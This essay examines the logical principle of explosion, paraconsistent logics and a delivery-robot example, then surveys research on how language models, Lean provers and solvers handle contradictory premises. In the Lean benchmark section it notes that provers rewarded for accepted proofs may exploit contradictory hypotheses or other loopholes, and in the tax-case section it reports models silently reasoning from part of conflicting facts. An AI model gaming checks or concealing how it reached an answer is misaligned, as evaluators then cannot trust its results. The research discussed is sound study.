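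Sgaravatti nevertheless grants Pinder and Caret's principle for the sake of argument. To infer something competently, a person must have at least an implicit grasp of why the premises support it. Someone who deliberately used explosion to conclude that Sveinn Björnsson was president could see that the same premises also entail that he was not. The inference would therefore have no bearing on whether the conclusion was true. Sgaravatti calls such a reason *inert* because any attempt to use it defeats it. Sandy may have such reasons, but they never make it rational for her to believe anything about Iceland.

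This also explains why the physicists avoided arbitrary conclusions, without a change of logic. Sensible people do not use methods that could just as easily lead them to a falsehood. Sgaravatti argues that this explanation is simpler than Caret's because it relies only on principles that both sides accept. It does not explain how the physicists chose which conclusions to draw.

Sgaravatti adds that dropping explosion does not entirely remove the problem. Most paraconsistent logicians allow classical reasoning about subjects they take to be consistent, as in logics that mark statements as consistent. If someone's beliefs about such a subject turn out to contradict each other, every statement again follows from them, and Pinder's argument would apply to these logics too.

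Sgaravatti's reply is persuasive as an account of how people reason, but less convincing for long arguments in which nobody notices that the conclusion depends on a contradiction. Sgaravatti argues that such cases do not count against explosion, because from the reasoner's point of view the conclusion follows from justified premises. That may show that the reasoner is not irrational, but a robot that speeds up because of an unnoticed contradiction can still injure somebody.

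### Wittgenstein's advice and Turing's reply

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a simpler version of this defence in *Wittgenstein's Lectures on the Foundations of Mathematics, Cambridge, 1939*: "just don't draw any conclusions from a contradiction". Alan Turing, who attended the lectures, replied that one could still reach any conclusion without going through the contradiction. William of Soissons's proof does this by using D and "not D" in separate steps, without ever joining them into "D and not D".

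Turing also worried about applications, such as a bridge that falls because engineers used an inconsistent system of calculation. *Contradictions and falling bridges* (Matthíasson, 2020) imagines engineers who derive 12 × 12 = 144 on one line and, much later, something equivalent to its negation. They intend to follow Wittgenstein's advice but do not notice the conflict, and an arbitrary conclusion enters the design. Wittgenstein answered that bridges fall because of wrong physical laws or mistakes in calculation. On Matthíasson's reading, this reply works if the engineers use a suitable paraconsistent logic, because drawing an arbitrary conclusion then counts as a mistake in calculation.

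The philosopher Charles Chihara had sided with Turing, with an example in which a computer checks the engineers' work. Matthíasson concedes in reply that a computer following Wittgenstein's advice would have to use a paraconsistent logic. A person can accept that a contradiction entails everything and simply decline to infer it. This concession matters for the robot because a program that adds every statement its rules allow will stop inferring something only if its rules change.

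The engineer could try to program the caution that Sgaravatti describes. Before accepting a conclusion, the program would check that the beliefs used to derive it are consistent. Sgaravatti suggests that Wittgenstein could have answered Turing's reply with a similar rule, which permits only conclusions that follow from a consistent subset of the premises.

The rule does not block William's proof if the program applies it one step at a time. The step from D to "D or T" uses only D, which is consistent. If the program stores the result, the next step uses "D or T" and "not D", which are also consistent with each other, so the program concludes that the ward is on fire.

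Accepting only strong consequences does not help once the program has stored its own conclusions. Suppose it infers "D or T" from D, infers "not D or T" from "not D", and stores both conclusions as ordinary beliefs. Every maximal consistent subset now contains both, and together they entail T, so contradictory beliefs about a door again lead the program to conclude that there is a fire.

The program can avoid this problem by recording which original beliefs each conclusion depends on. "D or T" then carries the label D, and T would carry the labels D and "not D". Since these labels contradict, the program rejects T. The conclusion that the parcel is on shelf 2 depends only on "shelf 1 or shelf 2" and "not shelf 1", which are consistent, so the program accepts it. In 1986, the computer scientist Johan de Kleer described a system that keeps such records, called an assumption-based truth maintenance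 system.

Harman's distinction can therefore protect a mechanical reasoner only if an engineer builds it in. The program may count T as entailed by its beliefs as long as it never infers T. In practice it then behaves like a program with a paraconsistent logic, and defenders and critics of explosion disagree mainly about whether its restrictions are rules of logic or rules for managing beliefs.

### Reasoning before the repair is finished

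Defenders of paraconsistent logic reply that an agent has to keep reasoning while its beliefs are inconsistent. A technician may take an hour to inspect the door, and the robot has deliveries to make in the meantime. Even after the robot corrects its beliefs about the door, it needs some protection from contradictions that nobody has found.

Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, argues that it is often better to reason from inconsistent beliefs than to make them consistent or use only a consistent part of them. People think of a table as solid and also as mostly empty space, and a scientist may need both descriptions. A robot that accepted only strong consequences could use neither. Some contradictions are also not worth repairing. Johnston's example is someone who forms inconsistent beliefs about welding during a lecture and will never think about welding again.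 Others do need to be resolved by a deadline, such as a conflict about whether somebody is in the corridor.

This reply is strong against AGM, which doesn't specify what to do until the agent has noticed the conflict. It is weaker against consistent subsets and probabilities, because both let the robot act before anyone has inspected the door. But both methods require the program to check for consistency or coherence, and the check may not finish in time. If it doesn't, the program must either reject the conclusion, which could leave the robot standing still, or accept it without knowing whether it rests on a contradiction.

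Minimal logic blocks the fire alarm without a consistency check, but it does not stop the robot from going at full speed. N4 blocks both conclusions without a check, but the robot cannot use it to infer where the parcel is. An engineer could use N4 for everything the robot infers automatically, and allow disjunctive syllogism only where the program has confirmed that the original beliefs behind the inference are consistent. If the check runs out of time, the robot cannot infer the parcel's location, but it does not speed up.

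## How AI systems respond to contradictory premises

So far, the delivery robot has been a program that follows rules its engineers choose. Many current agents run on language models, which have no fixed rules of inference, so only experiments can show whether such a model treats a contradiction as any of these logics would. Other systems pass a model's output to a program that follows fixed rules, usually those of classical logic. Explosion can occur in that program just as it does in William of Soissons's proof.

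### A chain of rules with one link denied

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each prompt contained rules about meaningless names. With letters in their place, the premises were:

- If X0, then X1. If X1, then X2. If X2, then X3. If X3, then X4. If X4, then X5.
- X0 holds.
- X2 is false.

The model had to say whether X5 is true, and could answer True, False or Indeterminate, with only Indeterminate counted as correct. The rules lead from X0 to X2, but the last premise is that X2 is false. Islam and colleagues negated X2 rather than X5 so that a model could not find the contradiction just by comparing the question with the premises. They also mixed in irrelevant rules, such as "if Y0, then Y1".

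Without the denial, the models did well, and all seven instruction-tuned models, which answer directly, followed chains of 128 steps without an error. With the denial, these seven usually answered True. Six never answered Indeterminate, and the seventh did so once in 320 prompts. The nine reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps first, scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

The position of the denial also mattered. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered Indeterminate 90% of the time when the denial came last and 55% when it came first. A 14-billion-parameter version did better when the denial came first. Each figure comes from only 20 prompts, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain. But in every logic considered here, what follows from a set of premises does not depend on their order, so a model whose answer changes with the order is not applying any of these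 logics consistently.

Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt had no instruction to answer Indeterminate if the premises conflicted. A model may have detected the conflict and still answered True because X5 follows from the rules.

### What each logic says about the chain

X5 follows from X0 by five uses of modus ponens, so minimal logic licenses the answer True, which this test scores as wrong. Minimal logic also licenses False, because the premises entail ⊥ and therefore "not X5". The other approaches give different results:

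| Approach | Does X5 follow? | Does "not X5" follow? | Matching answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical and intuitionistic logic | yes | yes | True and False |
| Minimal logic | yes | yes | True and False |
| R and N4 | yes | no | True |
| FDE and LP, with "not A or B" for "implies" | no | no | Indeterminate |
| Strong consequences of consistent subsets | no | no | Indeterminate |

In FDE and LP, modus ponens fails when X2 is both true and false, so the chain of inferences stops at X2. On the repair view, the agent can restore consistency by dropping the denial of X2, dropping X0, or dropping either of the first two rules. X5 follows only if the agent drops the denial, so X5 is not a strong consequence.

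The instruction-tuned models' answers fit R and N4 best. This is weak evidence about how the models reason, because a model that overlooked the denial would also answer True. The test cannot distinguish classical logic from minimal logic, since both give the same two answers.

### A benchmark in which every answer is False

In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) tested models on yes-or-no questions about small sets of facts and rules, then added a fact that contradicted the rest. Under their scoring rule, reasoning must stop at a contradiction, and the correct answer to every question is then False. Three small models, BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama, scored 100% on the original sets and 0% on the contradictory ones. GPT-4o, now an old model, answered False to 56% of 800 questions about contradictory sets.

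These scores are hard to compare because a small model got credit for a set only if it answered False to every question in it, whereas GPT-4o got credit for each question separately. A small model that answered False to three out of four questions in every set would still have scored 0%.

Many of the questions also had the answer False before the scoring rule applied. Bao and colleagues translated a sample of their questions for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Of the 42 questions about contradictory sets in that sample, 30 already had the answer False. If the sample is typical, a model that ignored the contradiction and otherwise reasoned perfectly would score about 71%, which is higher than GPT-4o's 56%. GPT-4o's score therefore does not measure how often it noticed a contradiction.

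Given A, "A implies B" and "not B", GPT-4o often pointed out the inconsistency in its written reasoning and then concluded B anyway. Bao and colleagues count this as a failure to act on the inconsistency it had noticed. But B follows from A and "A implies B" in minimal logic and in the logics R and N4, so concluding B is a mistake only if the agent ought to stop reasoning or report that B is disputed.

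Bao and colleagues then trained models to check premises first. The models learned to begin each answer by verifying the facts and to prefer answers that stop at a contradiction. The last stage of training rewarded answers that matched those of a simple rule-following program. Two models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, reached 100% on the contradictory sets. The training and test sets came from one template, so this result mainly shows that a model can learn the policy. A smaller model trained in the same way also scored 98.2% and 89.4% on contradictions from two other collections, LogicNLI and MNLI, which is better evidence that premise checking generalizes.

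The policy would be risky in an agent. In this benchmark, False means only that the reasoner should not accept the statement. If an agent stored each such answer as a negation, a single contradiction would lead it to negate every statement it was asked about, which is negative explosion learned through training. After the conflicting door reports, the robot would again conclude "not P" and go at full speed. Indeterminate is a safer answer because no rule can treat it as "not P".

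### Recent models and contradictory tax records

More recent commercial models also tend to keep reasoning despite a contradiction. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six models tax cases from a standard legal benchmark, along with the relevant law. In 108 cases they inserted a sentence that contradicted a stated fact, such as a couple's filing status. The models had to return the tax due, or a blank if the facts did not determine it.

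In one tax case, Alice earned $39,212 and filed separately from her husband, so she owed $6,621. After Sadowski and Chudziak added the sentence "Alice and Bob file jointly in 2017", GPT-5 mini still returned $6,621. The four models most accurate on ordinary cases gave the original answer in 63–76% of the contradictory cases and left at most 15% blank. When a necessary figure was missing, they gave the original answer less than 2% of the time. They could therefore decline to answer, but seldom did when the premises were contradictory.

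In a separate call, Sadowski and Chudziak asked the same four models whether the facts were complete and consistent, without asking for the tax. The models flagged 75–83% of the contradictory cases. A program that blanked the answer whenever this check reported a contradiction raised the share of blanks to 70–83% across all six models and lowered accuracy on ordinary cases by at most 5.1 percentage points.

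None of the logics predicts this pattern. A reasoner that used both filing statuses could derive two different amounts for the same tax and, as with the two distance readings, any other amount as well. The models usually returned a single ordinary amount, as if they had chosen one consistent part of the facts to reason from, and the user could not tell that they had done so. The second result is somewhat encouraging for an engineer who prefers to repair beliefs, because repair must begin with noticing the conflict. However, the check still missed about a fifth of the contradictions, and newer models have since surpassed all six.

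Step-by-step reasoning does not reliably help models handle conflicting information. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on rules that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". In one of its 20 patterns, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so a careful reasoner should draw no conclusion about whether he is a pacifist. Among models that scored above 75% when they answered directly, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy across the patterns by about 11% on average.

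### Explaining a contradiction away

An agent can also look for an explanation of how both statements might be true. If the door sensor reported at noon and the camera a minute later, somebody may have closed the door in between. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) tests whether models can supply such explanations. Its opening example is a woman who hates coffee but buys it every day, which makes sense if she fetches it for her colleagues.

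One test used 195 pairs of statements that a separate model, acting as judge, considered contradictory. An explanation succeeded if the judge found that it did not contradict the first statement and that the second statement followed from the explanation and the first statement together. The largest GPT-5.6 model tested did best of the 13 models, succeeding in about 63% of cases. For most models, making the second statement follow was harder than avoiding a contradiction with the first.

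These pairs were contradictions only in a loose sense. Chan and colleagues chose them from a set on which annotators had disagreed, and on average only 62 of 100 had called a pair contradictory. No explanation could reconcile D with "not D" if both describe the same door at the same moment. The ability to reconcile conflicting statements is useful to an agent but also risky, because a plausible explanation may be wrong. If the robot concludes that somebody closed the door when the sensor is actually broken, it will keep relying on the sensor.

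### A test that would detect explosion

None of these experiments includes a question about a statement unrelated to the contradiction, or about the negation of such a statement, so they don't measure explosion or negative explosion. A direct test would be easy to build. The chain test results do hint that the instruction-tuned models weren't relying on explosion, because they usually answered True, and explosion would support False equally well.

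The prompts that Islam and colleagues wrote already contain most of what it needs. The irrelevant rule "if Y0, then Y1" introduces a statement, Y1, that has nothing to do with X2. An experimenter could prepare two versions of each prompt, one with the denial of X2 and one without it, and add the rule "if Y1 is false, then G". Separate conversations would then ask whether each of three conclusions follows:

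| Conclusion | Without the denial, in any of the logics | With it, classical or intuitionistic | With it, minimal | With it, R, N4, FDE or LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y1 | no | yes | no | no |
| not Y1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| G | no | yes | yes | no |

The first question tests for explosion and the second for negative explosion. The third is about the inference that sends the robot down the corridor. The version without the denial is a control, because a model may wrongly answer that Y1 follows for reasons unrelated to the contradiction. The useful measure is how much more often it gives that answer when the denial is present.

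Language models are trained on logic textbooks, so one that recognises the example may answer that everything follows from a contradiction, even if it never uses that principle in its own work. A better test would give the model a task instead of a logic question. The model could receive the hospital's records, with or without the contradictory door reports, and then choose whether to raise a fire alarm and how fast the robot should move. The experimenter would count how often the contradictory reports changed either action.

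### Contradictory assumptions in a proof checker

Explosion is a practical problem when a language model writes proofs for a proof checker such as Lean. If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them. A model that misstates a theorem in this way may therefore obtain a valid but worthless proof.

In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) found such a case while AI agents were translating a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One entry approximates the complex zeros of the Fresnel integral whose real and imaginary parts are both positive, listing them by increasing absolute value. The Lean version listed them by increasing real part and assumed that the list was complete. No such list exists, because there are zeros with real parts as close to 0 as one likes, so none can come first.

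Lean accepted a proof that exploited the contradictory hypotheses. The language models that compared the Lean statement with the original judged it faithful, and every other checking method tested also accepted it.

Mei and Douglas caught the error by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a placeholder that Lean had no information about and rerunning the proof. The proof still worked, so it had never depended on the conclusion. This is very close to the missing test for language models, since it checks whether the system can prove an unrelated statement.

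The method needs a finished proof and detects a contradiction only if the proof uses it. If the hypotheses contradict each other but the proof doesn't use the contradiction, the proof fails for the placeholder and the method doesn't flag the theorem. Mei and Douglas also check for trivially provable statements. On 617 statements from research projects, the two kinds of check together raised 12 alarms, of which 8 were false.

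A version of Lean without explosion might not have blocked the Fresnel proof, because the hypotheses contradict each other about the sizes of numbers, and in arithmetic a false equation such as 0 = 1 can have the same effect as explosion.

Contradictory hypotheses also occur in the problem sets that developers use to measure provers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem that assumed a certain pattern did not repeat with any period smaller than N. Under the definition used, Lean could trivially prove that the pattern did repeat with a smaller period, so a prover could solve the problem from this contradiction without doing the intended mathematics. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a program that looks for hypotheses that cannot all be true. Unlike the placeholder method, it can examine a theorem before anyone has proved it.

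They ran this and other checks on about 10,000 problems, counting different versions of the same problem separately, and found 398 defects that a machine could certify. Half were statements assumed as axioms in the problem files, others were theorems with counterexamples, and a minority were contradictions. Even a few contradictory problems matter in training, though, because a prover rewarded for every accepted proof is also rewarded for exploiting a contradiction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect such provers to exploit any loophole that earns a reward.

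A contradiction among one theorem's hypotheses affects only that theorem, but a contradiction in Lean's axioms, or a bug in the software Lean relies on, would make every statement provable. One Lean command saves time by relying on compiled code, and bugs in that code have produced proofs of falsum. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that evaluators forbid or restrict the command and inspect the axioms each proof uses.

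### Solvers and contradictory policies

Other systems use a *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true. Such a system can test whether T follows from the premises by adding "not T" to them and concluding that T follows if the solver finds that the statements can't all be true. If the premises already contradict each other, the system will conclude that T follows, whatever T is.

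In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to translate questions for a solver called Z3. They count a claim as entailed only if the premises can all be true together. Otherwise the program reports that the premises are inconsistent and gives no verdict on the claim. A program can also detect inconsistent premises with two solver calls, one with the premises and the claim, and one with the premises and the claim's negation. If neither set can be true, the premises are inconsistent.

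The reasoner that Allen and colleagues built can still use other statements when it meets a conflict, but Sequent-Prover then gives no verdict on any claim. With the robot's beliefs as premises, Sequent-Prover could not confirm even M, that the robot can move, until someone resolved the conflict about the door.

A solver can help with the repair. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a program that stores each of a language model's answers and uses a solver to check, after each new one, whether all the stored answers can still be true together. If they cannot, the solver returns an *unsat core*, a group of answers that cannot all be true given the original premises. For the robot, the core would contain the two door reports and leave out the battery, but it would not show which report is wrong.

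A solver also checks only what the language model has written down. In an example from Ganguly and colleagues, the premises implied that an animal called Rockie was a rabbit or a squirrel, and the question was whether Rockie was a turtle. The premises did not rule out a rabbit being a turtle, so the expected answer was "uncertain". An untrained model added its own rules that rabbits and squirrels are not turtles, and answered "false". The added rules contradicted nothing, so a consistency check would have accepted them.

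Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells companies a check that translates their policies and their chatbots' answers into logic, then tests the answers against the policies. According to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, the check returns "impossible" if the policy or the user's question contradicts itself. For example, a policy might say both that all employees get vacation days and that no employees do, or a user might claim to be both a full-time and a part-time employee. An answer counts as valid only if the rules prove it and cannot also disprove it, so a contradictory policy cannot make every answer valid.

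The result can also list the contradicting rules, according to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckImpossibleFinding*, so the company can correct them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns against one source of these conflicts, rules with no condition, such as a bare statement that the user is eligible for parental leave. The check treats that statement as always true, so any message from a user who is not eligible contradicts it and produces "impossible".

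The check also has a time limit, and it returns "too complex" if the input is too long to analyse in that time. If the check finds a contradiction or runs out of time, the chatbot has no verdict on its answer, so the company has to decide in advance whether to send the answer anyway, withhold it or pass the question to a person.
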